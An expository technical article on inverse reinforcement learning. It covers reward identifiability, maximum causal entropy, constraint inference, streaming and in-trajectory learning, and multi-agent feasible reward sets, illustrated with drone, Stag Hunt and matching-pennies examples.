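# Inverse reinforcement learning for multi-agent systems and ongoing trajectories

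## Rewards, constraints and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for each thing the agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from optimal behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists independently reached very similar equations under the name of dynamic discrete choice.

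Two drones cross a room from opposite walls while someone who built neither of them watches. One flies straight. The other swings wide around a desk where a person is sitting, then slows near the middle until the first has passed. The watcher wants to know what each drone is trying to achieve (perhaps speed or battery life), whether the wide turn reflects a penalty for flying over people or an outright ban, and what both drones would do if somebody moved the desk. In inverse reinforcement learning, the watcher is called the *learner* and the drones are called *experts*, a term for any observed agent, regardless of skill.

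Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people want, are interested in inverse reinforcement learning because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example, since it is difficult to state exactly how a driver should trade one aim off against another. Demonstrations are often easier to obtain. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. People also react to each other. A driver may brake because of the car in front, but a learner that models the driver alone will attribute the braking to the driver's own preferences.

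### Decision processes and games

The standard model of a single agent is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and following it produces a *trajectory* $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards:

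$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Some behaviour is better explained by a constraint than by a reward. A *constrained* decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ and a budget $b$, and allows only policies whose expected discounted cost is at most $b$. If $b>0$, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes take costly actions as long as the expected discounted cost stays within the budget. If $b=0$, the constraint is hard and rules out every state-action pair with positive cost.

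The room holds two agents, though, and the best course for each depends on the other. A *Markov game* gives every agent its own action and its own reward function $r_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, and lets the next state depend on all the actions together. No policy is then optimal in isolation. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone:

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\;\ge\;J_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i',$$

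where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's policies. The *Nash gap* is the most that any agent could gain by such a deviation, so it is zero at an equilibrium. A constrained Markov game adds costs and a budget here too, for instance a cost whenever the drones come within a metre of each other.

### One behaviour, many rewards

The inverse problem is to find a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or, with several agents, an equilibrium, given the states, actions, transitions and discount factor. There are nearly always many such functions. Ng and Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which begins by characterising the set of all solutions, now usually called the *feasible reward set*. This set always includes some useless rewards. For example, if the reward is the same constant everywhere, every action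 is optimal, including the expert's.

Changes of unit do no better. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), compare rescaling a reward to counting in cents instead of dollars, and adding a constant to handing the agent some background income that it receives whatever it does. Neither changes which policy is best. (The constant does matter if the agent can end the episode early, since a bonus for every step is then a reason to dawdle.)

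*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the added terms are $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. When they are summed, everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot influence. Rewarding a drone for approaching the far wall, and penalizing it correspondingly for backing away, therefore does not change where it should fly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the proof to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, and the result holds for any transition probabilities. In a process that never ends, adding a constant $c$ is the special case $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$.

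Not knowing the expert's reward matters little if the aim is only to copy the expert. Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own reward, without finding out what that reward is. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as time in the air and time above people, then the expected reward is the same weighted sum of the *feature expectations*, the expected discounted totals of each feature. A learner that matches those totals therefore earns the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. But copying the expert is not enough to predict what the drones will do after somebody moves the desk.

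Researchers often resolve the ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) instead describes everything that a given kind of data leaves undetermined. Both approaches appear in the multi-agent literature, where ambiguity has another source, because a game can have several equilibria and the learner sees only the one that the agents played.

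### A model of fallible choice

Assuming that experts are optimal has an awkward consequence. If a drone takes the second-best route even once, a reward under which that route is second best gives the observed flight probability zero. The most popular repair is *maximum causal entropy* IRL, due to Brian Ziebart. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out as follows. Among all policies whose feature expectations equal the expert's, take the one that is most random, where the measure of randomness is the discounted causal entropy

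$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Equivalently, the expert maximises $J(\pi)+H(\pi)$, the reward plus a bonus for keeping its options open. The solution is the *soft Bellman policy*:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. In the ordinary Bellman equation, $V(s)$ would be the largest of the $Q$ values. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. It almost equals the best action's value when that action is far ahead of the rest, and is a little higher than the shared value when actions tie. An action whose value is 1 lower than another's is chosen about 2.7 times less often. The equations can be solved by starting from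 any guess at $V$ and applying them repeatedly. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that each pass is a contraction, so the guesses converge to the unique solution.

Causal entropy conditions at each step only on what the agent could know at that step, which matters when the world is partly random. An earlier version of the method gave each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Gleave and Toyer explain that, when chance is involved, this makes a risky short cut look attractive because the lucky trajectory through it has a high reward, as though the agent could control the random outcomes. In a deterministic world the two versions agree.

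The soft policy still does not identify the reward. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy giving every action positive probability, and for any function $v$ of the state at all, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, with $v$ as its value function. Counting shows why. With $n$ states and $k$ actions the reward has $nk$ unknown entries. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and so $n$ entries remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to continuous states and actions, with the same conclusion plus one proviso: rewards on state-action pairs that the expert never visits are also up for grabs.

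The scale of the reward, on the other hand, now affects the behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best action unchanged but makes mistakes rarer. A fallible expert therefore reveals more about the reward than a perfect one, whose choices show only which action is best and not by how much. Skalse and Abate prove that the soft policy determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where the learner watched the expert, whereas the set of optimal actions generally does not (it is guaranteed to do so only in a world with one state and two actions). This gain depends on the expert's mistakes having the assumed form, and nobody thinks that human error follows an exponential law exactly. Skalse and Abate also find that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

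### Fitting the reward

Write the reward as $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is the vector of features and $\theta$ the vector of unknown weights. The learner looks for the weights that make the observed actions most probable, so it maximises the discounted log-likelihood

$$\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)-V_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

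Now substitute the soft Bellman equation for $Q_\theta$. Each $V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign, as the future of step $t$, and once with a minus sign at step $t+1$. They cancel, much as the potentials did above, and only the first one survives:

$$\ell(\theta)=\theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

Differentiating the softened maximum gives an average over actions, weighted by the policy itself:

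$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\nabla V_\theta(s')\Big].$$

Unrolled over time, this is the expected discounted total of the features under $\pi_\theta$. Hence

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

which is observed features minus expected features. If the expert spends less time above people than the current model predicts, lower the weight on being above people. Gleave and Toyer point out that the cancellation is exact only if the demonstrations contain each transition at its true frequency, which is a fair approximation for a large dataset and a worse one for a handful of flights. A nonlinear reward, such as a neural network, has the same gradient with $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ in place of $\phi$. It loses the feature-matching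 justification, though it seems to work well in practice.

As an example, we can work through one update by hand. A drone can cross the room in one step by flying straight over the person, or in two steps by way of a corner. The first feature counts steps and the second counts steps above the person, with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$. The straight route has discounted features $(1,\,1)$ and the detour has $(1+0.9,\,0)=(1.9,\,0)$. Suppose the drone took the detour in four out of five flights, and the learner's starting guess is $\theta=(-1,0)$, which gives each step a reward of $-1$ and adds no penalty for flying above the person.

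Under that guess the straight route is worth $-1$ and the detour $-1.9$. The soft policy flies straight with probability $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-1.9})=0.71$ and goes round with probability 0.29. Averaging the features of the two routes gives:

| | Steps of flight | Steps above the person |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1.72 | 0.20 |
| Expected under the current policy | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| Observed minus expected | 0.46 | −0.51 |

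With a step size of 1, the new weights are $(-0.54,\,-0.51)$. Flying above the person now carries a penalty, and the predicted share of detours rises from 29 to 51 percent. Further updates raise it to the observed 80 percent.

The weights settle at about $(0.14,\,-1.26)$. The first has the wrong sign, since it gives the drone a small reward for every step it stays in the air. The data can't rule this out, because any weights with $0.9\,\theta_1-\theta_2=\log 4$ reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. These include $(-1,\,-2.29)$, where flight is penalised and flying over people is penalised much more, and $(1.54,\,0)$, where the drone takes the long way round because it is rewarded for flying, and flying over the person has no effect on its reward. The rewards given by all these weights differ from one another by potential shaping.

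If the detour is lengthened to three steps, the weights $(-1,\,-2.29)$ predict that the drone goes round 64 percent of the time, and $(1.54,\,0)$ predict 93 percent, although the two rewards gave identical predictions in the old room. Skalse and Abate show that, for all the standard models of the expert, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities carries no guarantee under another, however similar the two are. Part of the reason is that rewards may depend on the state an action leads to. If a gust is equally likely to push the drone left or right, a reward of 1 for landing left is indistinguishable from a reward of 1 for landing right, but the two can be told apart once those probabilities change.

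Watching the drone in both rooms would give a second equation in the same two unknowns, which is enough to determine both weights. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behavior in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to an added constant if the two differ enough.

### Two nested problems

The drone example had two parts that alternate, one adjusting the weights and one computing the policy that goes with them. Much of the later work writes this as a *bi-level* optimisation, in which the objective of one problem depends on the solution of another. In the form that Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt (leaving aside a term for prior knowledge), it is

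$$\min_\theta\;-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\; J_\theta(\pi)+H(\pi).$$

The upper level fits the reward to the observed actions. The lower level is an entire reinforcement learning problem that must be solved again whenever $\theta$ changes. This took two lines of arithmetic in the drone's room, but it may take hours on a realistic task, so much of the work in designing these methods goes into avoiding a full solution. A *nested-loop* method solves the lower problem almost completely before each change to the reward. A *single-loop* method alternates between one step on the policy and one step on the reward. It takes far less computation, but the policy always lags behind the reward it is supposed to match, which makes guarantees harder to prove.

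The entropy term also makes the upper-level objective well defined. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, study the general problem, in which the upper level may be any goal that depends on the resulting policy. Without entropy, several policies can tie for best, and the upper objective has no definite value until the tie is broken. Entropy gives the lower problem a single solution but changes the problem slightly, so their single-loop algorithm fades the entropy out as it runs to return to the original problem. Fading out the entropy raises the bound on the number of samples needed to bring the squared gradient down to $\epsilon$ from about $\epsilon^{-3}$ to $\epsilon^{-10}$.

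*Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) uses two nested problems to learn from several experts whose constraints are unknown. The outer problem estimates the rewards, and the inner problem learns the constraints together with the policies.

### A ban or a price

In a fixed environment, a large enough penalty in the reward can often do the same job as a constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that maximising $r$ subject to a limit on the cost $c$ is equivalent to maximising $r-\lambda^* c$ for the right multiplier $\lambda^*$. But $\lambda^*$ comes from solving that particular problem and differs in a different environment, so a penalty that replaces the constraint in one environment may not do so in another.

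With the same weights, $(-1,\,-2.29)$, the predicted share of detours drops below half when the detour reaches four steps, because its discounted penalty is then 3.44, compared with 3.29 for flying over the person. If the builder's instruction was never to fly over people, the fitted penalty has turned a prohibition into a trade-off, and in a long enough room the drone would fly over the person. A hard constraint rules out that flight however long the detour is. It is also a simpler description, because it specifies which places are forbidden and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

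The usual procedure for learning constraints resembles the one for rewards. Liu and colleagues illustrate it on a grid where an agent seeks the shortest path to a goal. With no constraint, the planned path crosses a region that the expert never enters, so the learner marks that region as forbidden and plans again. The new path crosses another region that the expert avoids, so the learner marks that too, and repeats the process until the planned path matches the demonstrated one.

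The procedure assumes that the expert wants a short path. Without that assumption, the learner couldn't tell whether an avoided region was forbidden or simply unattractive. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, so most methods of this kind treat the reward as given. One reliable sighting of the drone above the person is enough to rule out a hard constraint, so the drone that flew straight once in five flights was not obeying one. No number of detours can prove that a hard constraint exists, because a large penalty could also explain them.

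### When the data arrive

So far we have assumed a *batch* setting, where the learner has all the trajectories from the start and can go over them repeatedly before giving an estimate. With *streaming demonstrations*, complete trajectories arrive one after another, and the learner updates its estimate after each. The gradient above still applies, but the learner averages over a few recent trajectories, or uses a single one, instead of averaging over the whole dataset.

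*In-trajectory learning* updates after every state-action pair of an ongoing trajectory. Liu and Zhu motivate it with the example of rescuers who must infer a moving gunman's intention before the trajectory ends so that they can evacuate people in hiding. Another example is a broker who wants to learn from each day's trades which shares a customer prefers, before a competitor does.

The difficulty lies in the first term of the gradient, the observed features, which is a sum over the whole trajectory. When a drone is halfway across the room, only the *prefix*, the part already flown, is available, and the *suffix* is still to come. A learner could compare the prefix with an equally long stretch of its own predicted flight, but it would then be treating the drone's present position as the end of the journey, and if the drone had just turned towards the corner, the corner would appear to be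 its goal. The data are also dependent, since each position depends on the one before, while the usual proofs for streaming methods assume independent samples. Researchers also use a different measure of performance, *regret*, which is the learner's total loss accumulated along the way minus that of the best fixed parameter chosen in hindsight. For the watcher in the doorway, an estimate that becomes accurate only after the drones have met in the middle is too late to prevent a collision.

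## The Stag Hunt: what one observed equilibrium leaves undetermined

Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this old game theory example, the Stag Hunt, to show how little a learner finds out about a game by observing one equilibrium. In each cell below, the first number is hunter 1's payoff and the second is hunter 2's.

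| The real game | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. Both hunting stag is one, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. Both hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. The third is a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 1/4. Each hunter is then indifferent between stag and hare, because a 1/4 chance of 3 and a 3/4 chance of 1 are both worth 0.75 on average.

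A hunter's choice depends only on the advantage $u$ of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and the advantage $w$ of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. Here $u=3$ and $w=1$ for both hunters.

Now suppose a learner who doesn't know the payoffs sees both hunters go for stag every time. If this is an equilibrium, neither hunter would gain by switching, so $u\ge 0$ for each of them. The learner gets only this one inequality per player and learns nothing about $w$, because neither hunter ever had to respond to a partner who hunted hare.

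### Two wrong games that fit

Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of payoffs that satisfy both inequalities. The names are added here for convenience.

| The easy hunt | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

| The stand-off | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 2 |
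| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the easy hunt, $u=2$ and $w=-1$, so stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. The only equilibrium is for both players to hunt stag, so they no longer have a coordination problem.

In the stand-off, $u=0$ and $w=-9$. A hunter whose partner hunts stag is indifferent between stag and hare, but a hunter whose partner hunts hare strongly prefers stag. Both hunting stag is still an equilibrium, but only a weak one, since a hunter who switches to hare loses nothing. It is also an equilibrium for either hunter to hunt stag while the other hunts hare, or for one to hunt stag with certainty while the other mixes in any proportion. The real game has three equilibria, while the stand-off has infinitely many, including two pure ones in which the hunters do different things.

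Suppose hunter 2 loses the equipment for stag and can only hunt hare. In the real game, hunter 1 switches to hare. A learner using either of the inferred games would predict that hunter 1 keeps hunting stag, now alone.

If the goal is only to reproduce the behaviour, the easy hunt is harmless, since its one equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the real game. But a learner that solves the stand-off may choose the equilibrium where hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare, which gives both a reward of 0 in the real game. Hunter 1 could then gain 1 by switching and hunter 2 could gain 3, so the Nash gap is 3.

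Some payoff tables are even more degenerate than these. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) notes that in every game, any observed behaviour is an equilibrium if all payoffs are zero.

### The whole feasible set

For a Markov game with a pure equilibrium, where each agent has one definite action in each state, the feasible rewards have an explicit form. Write $\mathbf a$ for the actions of all the agents together. A reward function for agent $i$ is feasible exactly when there is some function $V_i$ of the state and some shortfall $g_i$ such that

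$$R_i(s,\mathbf a)=V_i(s)-g_i(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_i(s')\mid s,\mathbf a\big],$$

where

- $g_i=0$ if everyone takes the equilibrium action,
- $g_i\ge 0$ if agent $i$ alone departs from it, and
- $g_i$ is any number at all, positive or negative, if some other agent departs.

The terms in $V_i$ are potential shaping, as in the single-agent case. The shortfall $g_i$ is what agent $i$ loses relative to the equilibrium, and the equilibrium condition requires only that agent $i$ can't gain by deviating alone. The hunt has one state and one round, so $\gamma=0$ and the reward is $V_i-g_i$. For hunter 1 in the real game, $V_1=3$ and the shortfall from hunting hare beside a stag hunter is 3.

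(Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula sets the shortfall to zero whenever another agent departs. Taken literally, this would force those payoffs in the hunt to equal the equilibrium payoff, which would exclude both of their own example tables. The version above agrees with the examples.)

With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, an agent has $k^n$ payoffs in every state. The equilibrium condition compares only the $k$ payoffs in which everyone else behaves as observed, and it leaves the other $k^n-k$ unconstrained. This is two of the four payoffs for two hunters, and 1,020 of the 1,024 for five agents with four actions each. With a single agent, the number is $k-k=0$, because the learner can compare every action with the chosen one.

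Freihaut and Ramponi's second contrast with the single-agent case concerns value. All optimal policies of a single agent earn the same expected reward, so a learner that has found the true reward can match the expert by computing any of them. In the real hunt, the equilibria are worth 3, 1 and 0.75 to each player. A learner with exactly the right payoffs could still predict that both players will hunt hare, and would then be wrong about what they do and what they earn. Strategies from different equilibria can't be combined either. If one hunter follows the stag equilibrium and the other follows the hare equilibrium, both earn nothing.

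Ambiguity is still a problem in the single-agent case, since a constant reward is feasible there too, although Freihaut and Ramponi come close to suggesting otherwise. In games, even the right reward may not be enough to determine which equilibrium the agents will play.

Seeing more equilibria would narrow the set of possible rewards. If the learner also saw the hunters both choose hare, it could infer $w\ge 0$, which rules out the easy hunt and the stand-off. If it saw the mixed equilibrium as well, indifference would give $u=3w$, which fixes the payoff differences up to scale. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose a stricter definition of the feasible set, under which a reward must support every equilibrium of the original game. This definition is hard to use because a learner normally sees only the equilibrium the players settled on, and computing even one equilibrium of a general Markov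 game is intractable.

### Players who make mistakes

Their more practical remedy is to change the model of the players. In an *entropy-regularised* game, each agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, as the fallible expert of maximum causal entropy IRL does. The resulting equilibrium is a *quantal response equilibrium*: every agent plays every action with some probability, and plays better actions more often, given how the others actually behave. If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, a hunter's own probability $p$ of hunting stag satisfies

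$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,\big[q\,u-(1-q)\,w\big].$$

The bracket is the average advantage of stag. The precision $\beta$ is 1 divided by the weight on entropy, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Because the partner now sometimes hunts hare, $w$ affects behaviour, so the data contain some information about it.

In Freihaut and Ramponi's example the learner knows that the game is symmetric and that the hunters have precisions 0.5 and 1. (The paper describes these as weights on entropy, but the numbers only work out if they are precisions.) Hunter 1 hunts stag 78 percent of the time and hunter 2 does so 89 percent of the time. Substituting into the formula gives one equation for each hunter:

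$$0.89\,u-0.11\,w=2.53,\qquad 0.78\,u-0.22\,w=2.09.$$

The solution is $u\approx 2.97$ and $w\approx 1.03$, close to the true 3 and 1. The easy hunt and the stand-off no longer fit.

This is an improvement, but it depends heavily on assuming that the hunters have the same payoffs. If their payoffs may differ, each hunter has its own $u$ and $w$, and the learner has only one equation for each pair. Hunter 1's behaviour then fits $u=2.72$ and $w=-1$ just as well, and hunter 2's fits $u=2.40$ and $w=-1$. With these payoffs, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, which was also the defect of the easy hunt. Both sets of payoffs fit everything observed so far, but they lead to different behaviour if hunter 2 can only hunt hare. Hunter 1 then hunts stag 38 percent of the time under the true payoffs and 62 percent under the alternative.

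Equal precisions would also spoil the example. Both hunters would then behave identically, and the two equations would collapse into one.

Even with $u$ and $w$ known exactly, the learner can't infer from play which equilibrium the hunters prefer. Suppose each hunter receives an extra 10 whenever the partner hunts hare. This raises the payoff of both of the hunter's options equally, so behaviour doesn't change, but hunting hare together is now worth 11, while hunting stag together is still worth 3. The hunters' preference matters to anyone who hopes to use the inferred rewards to help them coordinate.

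The same limit appears in the general formula. For two agents with policies $\mu$ and $\nu$, and $\lambda=1/\beta$, agent 1's reward must satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}\big[R_1(s,a,b)\big]=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]+\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s).$$

This is the single-agent formula of Cao and colleagues, with agent 2 treated as part of the environment. The left-hand side is an average over agent 2's actions, so even if the learner knew $V$, it would find only agent 1's average reward for each action. If each agent has five actions, agent 1 has 25 payoffs in a state, but the learner obtains only five averages. Similarly, if one of two drones nearly always gives way, an observer can estimate the average value to the other of flying straight, but not its value in the rare case the observer cares about most, when neither gives way.

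Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward becomes identifiable, up to an additive constant, if the game is zero-sum and the reward is *separable*, meaning it is the sum of a term for each player's action. Separability is a strong condition because it makes the advantage of one action over another the same whatever the other player does, so in a one-round game neither player has a reason to react to the other. The Stag Hunt is not separable, and neither is any other coordination game.

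The claim that entropy leaves only one equilibrium, for which Freihaut and Ramponi rely on earlier work by Leonardos and colleagues, doesn't always hold. It holds in the stag hunt at precisions of 0.5 and 1. But when both hunters have a precision of 5, the same payoffs have three quantal response equilibria, in which each hunts stag about 1, 17 or almost 100 percent of the time. A learner can still recover the average rewards from whichever equilibrium it observes, since the formula doesn't require uniqueness. Predicting what the players will do in a new situation requires a unique equilibrium, which becomes less likely the more competent the players are.

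### How much data

So far the learner has known the transition probabilities and the players' policies exactly. Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples needed to estimate them. They assume a *generative model*, which lets the learner pick any state and any combination of actions and see what state comes next. This is much more than watching. For a pure equilibrium, sampling every combination equally often takes on the order of

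$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S|\,\prod_i|\mathcal A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, leaving out logarithms and constants. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal A_i|$ is agent $i$'s number of actions, and $\epsilon$ is the Nash gap that the learner will tolerate.

An error in the transition probabilities distorts the inferred reward in proportion to the values of future states, which can be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The reward error then accumulates over an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so the number of samples required grows with the square of both factors, which gives the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

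With ten states, five actions per agent, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about 810,000 samples for each combination of a state and joint action. Two agents have 250 such combinations, or about 200 million samples in total. Five agents have 31,250 combinations and need about 25 billion samples, and ten agents need about 79 trillion.

Almost all of this effort goes into learning how the environment works. To learn a pure equilibrium policy, the learner only has to see each agent act once in each state, which takes 50 observations for the five agents. If the transition probabilities were known, as they might be in a board game, the large term would disappear. The figures are upper bounds for one simple way of sampling, and Freihaut and Ramponi don't prove that every method needs as many observations. They do note that the exponential growth matches known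 worst-case results for learning a Nash equilibrium.

For two agents in a quantal response equilibrium, the bound on the number of samples has an extra factor of $1/\Delta_{\min}^4$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely action. If that probability is 0.1, the bound grows by a factor of 10,000. The learner takes logarithms of the action probabilities and also divides by the probabilities to isolate a single payoff from an average. Both steps magnify errors when an action is rare.

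More data doesn't shrink the feasible set itself. The guarantee is that for every truly feasible reward, the estimated set contains one whose equilibrium has a small Nash gap, and vice versa, but not that an arbitrary reward from the set will work. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) stress in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that new policies trained on the inferred payoffs may reach an equilibrium that is arbitrarily bad in the original game, unless further restrictions make the equilibrium unique.

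In an easy enough setting, one equilibrium can suffice. Freihaut and Ramponi ran an experiment on a three-by-three grid where two agents head for different goals. They recovered the feasible set from one pure equilibrium, chose a reward from it that penalised deviations from the equilibrium as heavily as possible, and then changed the grid. They compared this approach with *behaviour cloning*, which copies the experts' actions without inferring a reward. Cloning was sometimes better on the original grid when data were scarce, and it still did reasonably well when some upward moves failed half the time. When they put an obstacle in the middle, the cloned policy made agent 1 keep running into it, and the Nash gap reached its maximum. The policy computed from the inferred reward transferred better.

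### Zero-sum games

A learner can infer more about the payoffs if one player's gain is always the other's loss. It then has one payoff matrix $Q$ to find instead of two, both players' behaviour gives information about $Q$, and any positive amount of entropy makes the equilibrium unique. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this is enough to determine $Q$.

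Let player 1 have $m$ actions and player 2 have $n$. Comparing the probability of each action with that of action 1 gives

$$\sum_b\nu(b)\big[Q(a,b)-Q(1,b)\big]=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},$$

$$\sum_a\mu(a)\big[Q(a,b)-Q(a,1)\big]=-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

Once the learner knows the policies, these are $m+n-2$ linear equations in $mn$ unknown payoffs. For two players with six actions each, that is 10 equations for 36 payoffs. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, which leaves $d$ weights to find. The weights are unique if and only if the equations' coefficient matrix has rank $d$, meaning that $d$ of the equations are independent.

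The rank depends on how the players happen to play, and matching pennies shows why. Each player shows heads or tails, and player 2 pays player 1 a stake $\theta_1$ if the coins match, plus a bonus $\theta_2$ whenever player 1 shows heads. The equations become

$$(\nu_T-\nu_H)\,\theta_1-\theta_2=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\mu_T}{\mu_H},\qquad(\mu_T-\mu_H)\,\theta_1=-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\nu_T}{\nu_H}.$$

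If there is no bonus, both players choose heads half the time. The first equation then gives $\theta_2=0$, and the second reduces to $0=0$. The players would behave the same whether the stake was small or large. With any nonzero bonus, player 1's choices become uneven, the rank rises to two, and the learner can work out both the bonus and the stake.

When the rank condition holds, the method estimates the policies from observed action frequencies and solves the equations by least squares. The squared error in the payoff matrix falls in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ observed rounds, and grows with $m^2+n^2$. When the condition fails, the method returns the set of all weights, up to a chosen size limit, that satisfy the estimated equations to within a tolerance. With high probability this set contains every feasible choice of weights within the limit, and it converges to the true feasible set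 at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$.

Liao and colleagues suggest taking the smallest weights in the set when a single answer is needed. This choice is stable, but in matching pennies without the bonus it gives a stake of zero, the degenerate solution that the analysis was meant to avoid.

For Markov games, the method works backwards from the last step. At each step, it uses the equations above to find the value of each combination of actions, then subtracts the expected value of the next state to get the reward. The reward at a given step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and at every later one.

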